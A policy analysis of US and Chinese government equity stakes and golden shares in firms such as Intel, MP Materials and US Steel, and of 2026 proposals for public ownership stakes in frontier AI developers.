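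The US government has no stake in Nvidia, but it may have influenced who runs the company. In November 2026, Nvidia's board refused to take back Jensen Huang, who had lost his post as chief executive in a scandal that Congress was investigating. Days later it reinstated him. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that Trump had publicly called for Huang's return and took credit for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said. *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that administration officials had spent the weekend working on the matter and had offered the company assurances. The board said it acted in the interests of stockholders, employees and customers, and it may have had other reasons to change course. If Trump's account is right, the government had more effect on who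 runs Nvidia than the Intel agreement would allow it to have at Intel.

### Why MP Materials gave up more control

The Pentagon has no votes at the rare-earth miner MP Materials either, but it backed its covenants with money the company would struggle to replace.

The US government agreed to buy the company's output and guaranteed a minimum price. Moyer calls the result a nearly guaranteed profit. Because the company could expect that income, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital and private banks could arrange more than $1 billion in loans. In return, the covenants set target activity levels for the plants the company must build or expand.

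If MP Materials broke its covenant by selling magnets to a prohibited buyer, the Pentagon could demand repayment of its loans and stop buying at the same time. The company would then need a new lender just as it lost its best customer, a risk few boards would take for one sale. Ordinary votes would be a poor substitute for the covenant, which the Pentagon can enforce alone. Tierney puts the Pentagon's stake at 15%, so the other stockholders could outvote it on every question.

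The arrangement also makes it hard for the Pentagon to stop buying, because doing so would damage the mine it paid to expand, and MP Materials knows this. Moyer cites the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who found that communist Hungary kept rescuing state-backed firms that lost money. A government that owns part of a strategic supplier may likewise keep paying when it should enforce the contract.

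In a similar deal for computing capacity, an agency could promise to rent a block of chips for several years at a minimum price, and the data-centre firm could promise to keep those chips available and to refuse listed customers. Of the federal stakes described here, the one in Intel comes closest, because the Secure Enclave award pays for protected production. But Intel's obligations come from that award, which it won before the government owned any of its shares.

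### The smaller stakes, and which of them are signed

Commerce has since asked for shares from much smaller companies. In December 2025 it moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a start-up developing laser technology. SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum software company that began inside Google's parent Alphabet, received a $500 million research award. In return, Commerce gets a minority stake and, according to Reuters, royalties if the company develops materials it can license to industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the royalties in particular. Under the usual rules for federally funded inventions, a company keeps the invention and the government gets a free licence to use it.

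In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced stakes in nine quantum-computing firms in one week. Roytburg describes these as closer to term sheets, which set out the main points of a deal before the parties sign a full contract. In July, the department signed letters of intent worth up to $874 million for stakes in seven more companies. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) lists up to $300 million for the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, $245 million for Kepler and $140 million for Multibeam.

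| Company | What the government gets | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Shares with promised votes; warrants | Signed and closed, August 2025 |
| MP Materials | Preferred stock, a warrant and covenants | Signed, July 2025 |
| xLight | A stake on undisclosed terms | Moyer counts it as acquired; no securities filing |
| SandboxAQ | A minority stake and royalties | Award announced; private company |
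| Nine quantum firms | Stakes on terms still unclear | Closer to term sheets, May 2026 |
| Seven chip firms | Minority, non-controlling stakes | Letters of intent, July 2026 |

The Commerce Department describes its stakes in SandboxAQ and the seven chip firms as "non-controlling". This means it can't run the companies, but it may still have a veto over a sale or a right to see the accounts. Outsiders can check the Intel terms because Intel has to publish them. They can't check xLight's terms in the same way, because xLight is private and files nothing with the securities regulator.

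The whole portfolio has grown quickly. CSIS counted $10 billion in February 2026. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, the fullest public list, kept by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, counts $26.7 billion across 30 deals since January 2025. Intel accounts for a third of the money. The Commerce Department has 17 of the deals, the Pentagon seven, the Development Finance Corporation six and the Energy Department two. The agency counts add up to 32 rather than 30, probably because some deals involve two agencies. CFR's total appears to leave out the July letters of intent, since Roytburg published the same total four days before they became news. Including them would bring it to 37 deals and about $27.6 billion.

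Cato's list reached 23 stakes with the addition of SandboxAQ, including the golden share in US Steel. Cato's and CFR's lists differ partly because they have different dates and partly because they use different definitions of a stake. CFR includes "quasi-equity" and deals that agencies have announced but may not have completed.

The government's access to AI computing depends more on what kinds of companies it invests in than on how many. Intel, GlobalFoundries and xLight are in the business of making chips or chipmaking tools, and MP Materials mines and processes metals. None of the companies named here rents out frontier compute. The government has bought stakes in the supply chain for future chips, and these give it no say over the clusters now in use.

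### Does the law allow it?

Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own shares, according to Roytburg. Congress designed that authority in 2018 for development projects abroad. Commerce and the Pentagon rely on broad readings of laws that do not mention owning companies.

Commerce appears to base its authority to take shares on a phrase in the CHIPS Act. The law lets it enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the secretary thinks appropriate, and require payments in return for support. Commerce interprets shares as a form of payment. Cato argues that Congress never clearly authorized the department to become a stockholder. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the law, says it was never meant to let the government take a major stake in a company.

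Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to require equity stakes, which Congress did not adopt. Tierney counts this against the Intel deal, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Congress may decline to require stakes without wishing to forbid them. Tierney also quotes the lawyer Peter Harrell, who thinks the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes in private companies, meaning a claim that is at least plausible in court.

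The Pentagon bought its MP Materials shares under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first and pay to expand production. The DPA allows purchases that strengthen the defence industry, and the Pentagon treated the shares as one. Earlier administrations used laws like this for subsidies, grants and loans. CFR's *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* calls the shift to taking shares potentially illegal.

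A stockholder, Paisner, is asking a court to cancel the government's shares in Intel, arguing that no law authorises them. The challenge came from a stockholder because a company that has taken the money has little reason to contest the deal's legality. Paisner sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

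Paisner also argues that Intel received nothing of value, because the government merely paid what it already owed. Trump gave this argument some support when he wrote "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL", but it looks weaker than the one about authority. By Paisner's own figures, as of June 2025 Intel had earned only $850 million that the government had not yet paid. Most of the $5.7 billion still depended on the grant agreement, and Lutnick had reportedly signalled that he might withhold such grants. Early payment without the conditions was surely worth something to Intel, even if it was worth much less than the shares.

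If Paisner wins, Commerce could lose both its shares and its warrants, and with them its only special leverage over a sale of Intel's factories. The CHIPS Act's limits on foreign expansion do not depend on the share agreement. Intel told investors from the start that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal void.

### No public ledger

The government publishes no single list of what it owns. CFR staff compile the most complete account from open sources. When Roytburg asked about this, a Treasury spokesperson replied that agencies report their holdings "in different ways", depending on the legal authority for each holding. The Development Finance Corporation said it records its shares as investment assets and manages them case by case. The White House did not immediately respond.

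Part of the problem is the budget rules, which agencies mostly use for grants and loans. The rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide little means of recording returns. By July 2026 the Intel stake had risen in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, but no budget document showed the gain.

The US government managed its last large portfolio of company shares under much closer supervision. It acquired those shares through the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress created in October 2008 to rescue the financial system. Congress gave the programme a special inspector general, who reported every quarter, and a congressional oversight panel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, also examined the programme. Still, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the rescued companies did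 with the money.

No equivalent watchdog oversees the government's current stakes, although the possible conflicts of interest are at least as serious. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to ethics filings that Roytburg cites. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage the assets in a trust. An inspector general could ask which officials knew of Intel's plans and when, and could obtain the xLight and SandboxAQ contracts to see whether either gives Commerce a veto.

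## How can one share or a 1% stake give a government a veto?

US Steel's charter requires the consent of the holder of its golden share for certain decisions. The US government can use that one share to stop the company from closing a plant, while its 8% stake in Intel gives it no say over when Intel builds a factory. Chinese state bodies get comparable rights by buying about 1% of a company's operating unit and negotiating special terms.

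### The Class G share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for security risks. President Trump changed course in June. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (The White House, 2025), prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement, which sets conditions for clearance, and keep complying with it.

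One condition was a single share of Class G preferred stock. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, explain that the government cannot transfer the share, earns no dividends from it and gets no ordinary votes. It can appoint and remove one director and refuse consent to listed decisions. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list from the June 2025 charter. Without written consent, US Steel may not:

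- amend the charter, except as the security agreement allows;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
- cut, waive or delay scheduled capital investments;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035;
- ignore the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade cases;
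- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index;
- take direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States.

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. The last one exempts changes "intended to benefit" the company, and a company could describe almost any change that way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said the share would stop US Steel from moving production or jobs abroad, according to Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025), but none of the ten items directly includes that restriction. It may be in the security agreement, which neither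 side has published in full.

The charter makes any act taken without the required consent void from the start, so a company that bought a protected plant without that consent would risk not owning it. Cravath notes that under an ordinary security agreement, CFIUS would have had to rely on fines and other remedies after a breach.

The terms are less novel. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global (2025) that the arrangement was "not that different from what CFIUS often does". But he knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government or accepted a spending target as a condition of clearance.

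### Who gives consent?

U.S. Steel's charter names Donald Trump and requires consent from him or someone he designates while he is president. Under any other president, consent must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* quotes the White House as saying the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording contradicts this. The practical difference may be small, since both departments answer to the president.

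On 20 November 2025, Trump gave the consent powers to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*). Trump also appointed David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer who took part in the Intel talks, to U.S. Steel's board.

Dividing the job between two people fits the advice of the lawyers who studied Porsche's dispute with Zync, because Kimmitt can refuse consent on the government's behalf without owing a director's duties to US Steel. The government also gets information from a committee of three independent directors at the company, who must report to it on compliance.

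The list above comes from what The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies as the fifth version of the charter. Trump's letter cites a sixth version, so some of the wording may have changed.

### Did the share save Granite City?

In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate the work in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay off any of the plant's roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. On 19 September it reversed the decision. Three days later the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

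By the White House's own account, Trump threatened to use the share but did not need to. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, counts the episode as a veto, which slightly overstates what happened.

US Steel could have argued that the charter allowed its plan. The charter forbids idling the plant but allows "Temporary Idling", and a plant that keeps all its staff but stops processing slabs isn't obviously idle. The company said it was complying with the security agreement. It declined to discuss the White House's claim, saying only that it had "found a solution" for using slabs at the plant. The steelworkers' union and a local congresswoman had also objected to the plan, but the timing suggests that the share influenced the outcome and perhaps decided it.

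In December 2025, US Steel began restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces, a decision that U. S. Steel (2025) attributed to customer demand. By March 2026, it had hired about 400 people for the furnace, according to U. S. Steel (2026). The ten consent rights let the president block the plant's closure, but none would have let him order the restart or otherwise make the company produce more steel.

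### China's special management shares

China's version of the golden share began as a media policy. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). A year later the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*.

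ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1% of its main domestic unit to a state-backed fund's subsidiary in April 2021. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner ByteDance’s main* reported that a government official, Wu Shugang, joined the unit's board. Wu has a say over strategy, investment, mergers, profit-sharing and content, according to Mezha.Media's summary of a Financial Times report. In January 2023 an entity under the internet regulator's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba unit, and people familiar with the purchase said it was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The unit's new director had the same name as an official at the regulator.

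One director among several can't block a decision by voting, so any veto has to come from the unit's articles or from a contract with the investor. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said the investments in ByteDance and the social media company Sina had given the state a director, vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say over content. The Irish Times found that the government's rights in many other deals were unclear.

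A 1% stake can give a state influence over most of a business if the state buys it in the operating company. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) provides an example. Investors in Weibo, Sina's social media platform, buy shares in a Cayman Islands holding company. The holding company controls Weibo's main Chinese operating company, Weimeng, through contracts and owns none of its equity. The state-linked investor owns 1% of Weimeng itself. Weimeng, a sister company and their subsidiaries brought in 86% of Weibo's revenue in 2025.

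### Do these stakes reach AI developers and their chips?

ByteDance and Alibaba both develop AI models and run large clouds, but the evidence does not establish that Beijing has a shareholder's veto over their compute. Wu's reported say over strategy and investment at ByteDance could in principle extend to data-centre spending, but that is an inference from a summary of his role. The state's 1% stake at Alibaba was in a unit tied to video and browsing, and would carry no formal rights in a separate cloud company.

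State funding of AI developers is easier to document. In March 2025 Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors that included a Hangzhou city fund. A state-owned group from the city of Zhuhai added 500 million yuan the same month. These investments show that cities will pay to have AI companies nearby, but they aren't evidence that a city can veto a model or redirect a computing cluster.

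The Chinese state owns much larger stakes in chip makers. China set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014, and gave its third phase 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Big Fund buys ordinary minority stakes, some of them large. In May 2020, SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, announced that its share of its advanced-chip subsidiary in Shanghai would fall to 38.5%. The Big Fund's first two phases would own 37.6%, and two Shanghai government funds would own the rest. With more than 60% between them, the state funds wouldn't need a golden share to win a vote, and they are also the most likely source of money for the next factory.

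### What the Party and the law add

The Chinese government had ample control over Alibaba before it bought a 1% stake in any part of the company. Regulators halted the $37 billion share offering of Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant Group, in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, almost two years before the government bought the stake.

Chinese law imposes several duties on companies whether or not the state owns a share in them. Company law requires them to support the activities of their internal Communist Party organisations. A party committee has no shareholder's veto at a private company, but managers may belong to it and take its views seriously. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Under rules from 2023, developers must pass a security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could influence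 opinion.

Beijing's most direct intervention in compute came from a regulator. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D AI chip. If the same agency can tell the whole industry which chips to buy, a 1% stake is probably most useful for learning about plans early and settling matters too small for a public order. Oster and Osawa, writing in The Information, likewise treated the ByteDance stake as part of a wider effort to oversee social media and news.

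### Rewriting the US Steel list for a compute firm

About half of the US Steel clauses would transfer to a data-centre or cloud company with small changes, but each would leave a gap.

| US Steel clause | Version for a compute firm | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No headquarters or incorporation abroad | Same wording | Installing new chips in foreign data centres |
| No closing, idling or selling listed plants | Named data centres | Moving the best chips out of a site that stays open |
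| No cuts or delays to scheduled investment | A schedule of sites, power and chip purchases | Renting all the new capacity to one foreign customer |
| No material purchase of an American competitor | Same wording | Leasing a competitor's clusters for ten years |
| No direct aid from the Japanese government | No money from listed foreign states | Selling computing time to those states' companies |

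The closure clause would need the most careful drafting. At Granite City, the two sides could have argued over whether a fully staffed plant was idle. The same argument would be harder to settle at a data centre, because a company could keep the building open after shipping the newest chips elsewhere. The clause should therefore cover the chips as well as the building. It should also specify what happens when the company replaces the chips, since a chip from 2026 will be of little use by 2035.

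None of the clauses in the table affects which customers get computing time. To influence that, the government would need to add at least a customer clause like Tarn's, written to count a customer's affiliates together, and an allocation clause requiring the company to keep a block of chips available for the government or approved users. A veto cannot require the company to act, as an allocation clause does, so the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials is a better model for that clause than the US Steel share.

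Timing also matters more in computing. A steel company can wait weeks for permission to close a plant, but a cloud company may sign several customers in a day. Requiring consent for every customer would be unworkable, so the clause would have to apply only to very large or long commitments. The government would also need regular data on customers and usage to know when a company had crossed the threshold.

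The share must also be in the right company, since a golden share in Crusoe couldn't stop Oracle from renting its Abilene chips to a different developer. The government would also need a way to get the share. Nippon Steel accepted the terms because it couldn't buy US Steel without clearance. An American-owned cloud company that isn't seeking foreign investment doesn't need that clearance, so the government would have to offer it something else, such as a grant, a loan or a large contract.

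### Is a golden share worth having?

The best argument for a golden share is that the government can control a few important decisions without spending billions on stock. The company also knows in advance which decisions need consent. The Harvard Law Review article adds that a veto is more flexible than a fixed prohibition, because the company can try to persuade the government to agree. That flexibility would be useful in AI, where a reasonable limit on chip sales or leases may look foolish two years later.

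The same flexibility gives whoever holds the share wide discretion. Article VI of the June charter, which contains the list, sets no deadline for the president's answer, does not require him to give reasons and does not limit him to security grounds. A president could approve a plant sale for a political ally and refuse the same sale to a critic. In the 2026 wage talks at US Steel, labour experts thought the share might help the union by keeping jobs from moving abroad, though it does not stop moves to non-union plants in the United States. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), the law professor Alvin Velazquez called the share "a wild card" under a president without firm union loyalties.

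Many European governments kept golden shares when they privatised state companies, and the European Court of Justice struck down a number of them for restricting the free movement of capital. In *Commission v France*, decided in June 2002, the court rejected a share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine that required a minister's approval before an investor could pass certain ownership thresholds, because investors had no precise criteria for when he might refuse. In *Commission v Belgium*, decided the same month, it upheld shares that let a minister oppose certain decisions about gas pipelines and other strategic energy assets, because he had to act within strict time limits and give reasons, and companies could challenge him in court.

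These rulings don't bind the United States, but the Belgian conditions would fix much of what is wrong with the US Steel charter. Similar conditions for compute could give the government ten working days to object, require it to give a written security reason, and allow a quick appeal. Companies have good reason to insist on these conditions because they would leave the government less freedom to bargain.

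In *Commission v Netherlands* (2006), which concerned the telephone company KPN and the postal company TNT, the court also reasoned that a state's refusal to approve an important decision could depress a company's share price and so make the shares less attractive to investors. That prediction is sensible, but the court did not measure the effect. It can't be measured at US Steel either, because Nippon Steel owns all of the company's ordinary stock and the market no longer sets a price for it. At a listed cloud company, the effect would quickly show in the share price, and stockholders would bear any loss.

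Foreign governments may object as well. Months before Trump took his share in US Steel, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a law to remove companies with a "Chinese golden share" from American stock exchanges. Another country could apply the same reasoning to an American cloud company that needs the president's consent for decisions about its customers. It could bar the company from public contracts or tell its banks and hospitals to rent elsewhere. That risk may be tolerable for a company with mostly domestic customers, but a cloud company that earns much of its revenue abroad could lose far more revenue from a clause about customers than from a promise to keep its headquarters in the United States.

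## What would a government stake in an AI developer change?

None of the federal stakes described so far is in a company that trains the strongest AI models. In 2026 President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that the public own part of such companies. The proposals range from a small gift of shares to half of each company's stock. Only Sanders has published rules for how the government would use its votes.

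### What had anyone signed by December 2026?

Trump raised the idea aboard Air Force One on 5 June. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He said he had already spoken to the companies, though the Miami Herald noted that he gave no specifics. The claim surprised some of the leading developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

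On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months and had outlined a public wealth fund in April, Fortune (2026) reported. The proposal was modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. Altman also wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% each, according to Moon (2026). It is unclear whether the shares would carry voting rights.

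Sanders introduced his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on 18 June. It would take half the stock of every large AI company as a one-time tax. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Finance Committee that day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

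Anthropic's alternative is a tax-funded dividend, which would not require the government to own shares. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* still counts Anthropic as a supporter of the general idea, because the company once proposed national wealth funds "with stakes in AI".

| Proposal | What the government would get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's remarks | Stakes of unstated size | No published terms |
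| OpenAI's offer | Up to 5%, as a gift to a public fund | Press reports of talks; no signed agreement made public |
| Sanders's bill | Half of every class of stock, with votes and directors | In committee |
| Anthropic's alternative | Tax revenue and no shares | A policy idea |

The administration has kept buying into other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported on 1 December that the government could take a stake in Nvidia next. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reported that Trump had not yet taken that proposal to Nvidia and that nobody had published a size or price.

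### Who controls the developers now?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that sells ChatGPT. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the stock in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. But the foundation alone holds a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time.

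The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, protects this arrangement. The company needs the foundation's written approval to create almost any new shares that vote on directors. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. However, there was little separation between the two boards when the new structure took effect, because every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

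California obtained rights over OpenAI without owning shares in it. OpenAI must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or to a weakening of its own Class N rights. Senior managers must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. The US government has no comparable right at Intel.

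Anthropic splits power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The founders' Class F share, described earlier, will carry just over half the votes on general stockholder matters.

xAI, the developer of Grok, is part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls most of the votes. The government couldn't take 5% of xAI alone unless SpaceX created separate shares for it. It would own a piece of the rockets and satellites as well.

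### Could the government stop a release?

If a developer planned to release a model that federal officials thought was too dangerous, a government with a 5% stake and no votes could do nothing as a stockholder to stop it. At OpenAI, votes on a 5% stake would add little, because the foundation would still choose the directors.

With a board observer, the government would probably learn of the planned release early and might see the results of safety tests. Kolter attends OpenAI's board meetings as an observer and gets all the safety information the directors get, but he can stop a release only because he also chairs the committee with that power. To stop a release, a federal observer would have to persuade Kolter's committee or a regulator with its own authority, and the observer agreement might forbid sharing the company's test results with the regulator.

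The effect of a 50% stake depends on how a company elects its directors. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a new seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as the shares allow. Fortune (2026), describing the plan before the text was released, expected "equal board seats". At many companies the commission would get more than that, because in an ordinary Delaware election the candidates with the most votes win and some stockholders never vote. A holder of exactly half the stock could therefore usually fill every seat.

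OpenAI would be an exception. The bill requires companies to issue new shares of every class to the government, whatever their charters say, so the government would get half of the Class N stock. The commission and the foundation could then block each other's candidates, and the bill has no tie-breaker. Directors normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a deadlock would at first leave the directors chosen by the foundation in charge.

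If the commission's directors won a majority, they could hold back a profitable model with less legal risk than blocking a loan to Zync posed for Porsche's director. The bill lets them put public safety and worker welfare ahead of the company's finances and protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

Stopping one model is easier under the bill than slowing down the industry. When Sanders introduced the bill, his Senate office said he wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down". But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. If the commission's directors delayed releases at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' other stockholders would have a good argument that the commission had broken this rule. If the directors delayed releases at only one company, the other could take its customers.

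### Could it choose the military uses?

A small government stake would matter even less in an AI developer. A developer decides which military work to accept when it negotiates contracts and usage policies, and a shareholder with 5% and no voting rights has no part in those negotiations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about a contract.

A government board observer would have a conflict of interest when the board discussed how far to give way to the Pentagon, because the observer would be reporting to the other side of the deal. The company would want to exclude the observer from those discussions, much as it might when the board receives legal advice. The right to attend meetings would therefore be weakest on the subject that interested the Pentagon most. OpenAI's board includes a retired US Army general, Paul Nakasone, but he is an independent director and owes his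 duties to the company and its mission.

If the government held a 50% stake, parts of it could oppose each other. The commission's goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They don't include national defence, although one of the seven commissioners would represent public safety or national security interests. The commission's directors could support a company that refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons. A differently chosen commission could push a reluctant company to accept the same work on public safety grounds.

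The president would appoint the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections against removal, so a president might be able to replace commissioners who obstructed the Pentagon.

### Could it divide the compute?

Developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers. Managers usually decide the split, within budgets that the board approves, and ordinary stockholders don't vote on it. A board observer might see the capacity plan but couldn't change it.

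The bill that would give a commission half the stock of AI companies defines those companies broadly. It covers firms with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, chips for them, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The commission would therefore own half of each data-centre operator and chip maker covered, as well as half of each developer. The bill is the only one of the proposals that would give the government shares in the companies that run frontier compute.

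The bill's payout rule could influence how companies use that compute. Congress could draw 5% of the fund's value every year, but no payment may force the fund to sell its shares. If the commission kept all the shares, the cash would have to come from company dividends. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so the annual payment would be $350 billion. The companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because the holders of the other half of their stock would receive the same dividends. That would give directors a reason to favour paying customers over research, including safety research. This is conjecture, and the commission could avoid the problem by selling some shares or paying out less.

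Large companies would also have to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. Google, for example, would have to decide which of the data centres shared by its search engine and AI models would go to the new company.

OpenAI's agreement with its foundation is a better model than any of these stakes for a government that wants computing time. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and AI models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This is close to the allocation clause that the US Steel charter lacks. A government could ask for such a clause in a contract or as a condition of a grant.

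### The case for public ownership

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth. He also wants the public to have a say in decisions such as those that could put many people out of work.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend for decades, which is fairly good evidence for the first half of this argument, that a state fund can distribute money. The amounts vary a lot. The findings in Sanders's bill list $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund holds a broad range of investments, so its record is weak evidence on whether a government should own large parts of a single industry.

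OpenAI's offer would produce much smaller cheques than Alaska's fund does. The Alaska fund has over $89 billion for fewer than a million people, while OpenAI's 5% would be worth less than half as much and be shared among about 340 million. If a federal fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's shares would yield about $6 per person annually. Gifts of 5% from every company covered by Sanders's bill would yield about $100, and the bill itself would yield slightly more than $1,000. A small stake would make Americans rich, as Trump hopes, only after enormous further growth.

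Sanders's bill would give the public more money by taking it from existing stockholders and later investment. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the government, raises $10 billion by selling shares. The free shares would move about $5 billion of value from the existing private stockholders to the government. The rule would also apply to shares paid to employees. Developers that sell stock to pay for chips would probably borrow more and build less.

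Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat a company that reincorporates overseas as American if its old owners keep a majority or its managers stay in the United States, but that wouldn't stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

There is weaker evidence that a government stake would give the public a voice. Shares do so only if they carry votes and someone is free to use them. The federal government's shares in Intel, the likely model for any passive stake, carry votes, but the government agreed to vote with Intel's board. California owns no shares in OpenAI, yet it negotiated more of a voice in that company than the Intel shares give the federal government.

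### Owner, regulator and customer

A government that owned part of OpenAI would also write the rules for AI, enforce them, and buy OpenAI's products. Critics fear that it would favour the company over its competitors, or combine its roles to make the company obey.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the simplest version of the first argument, that a government with shares gains financially when the companies grow. By itself, this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the federal government already gains from the growth of every profitable company by taxing corporate profits at 21%. A rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost a fund with a 5% stake about $4 billion, which is trivial in the federal budget. The same fall across the industry would cost Sanders's much larger fund $700 billion, and households would notice the smaller dividend.

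A stake in one developer would give the government a financial reason to favor it over its competitors, which taxes don't do because they apply to all of them. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, a contract with OpenAI would help the fund. Anthropic would have reason to suspect that this influenced the choice of supplier, even if officials never considered it. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns more broadly that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. Its prediction about innovation is plausible but untested, since no government has yet owned half of a leading AI developer.

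Kornai's work on communist Hungary provides better evidence that governments keep supporting companies they own. Hungarian firms had little private capital to turn to, so the pattern might be weaker at an American developer. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money.

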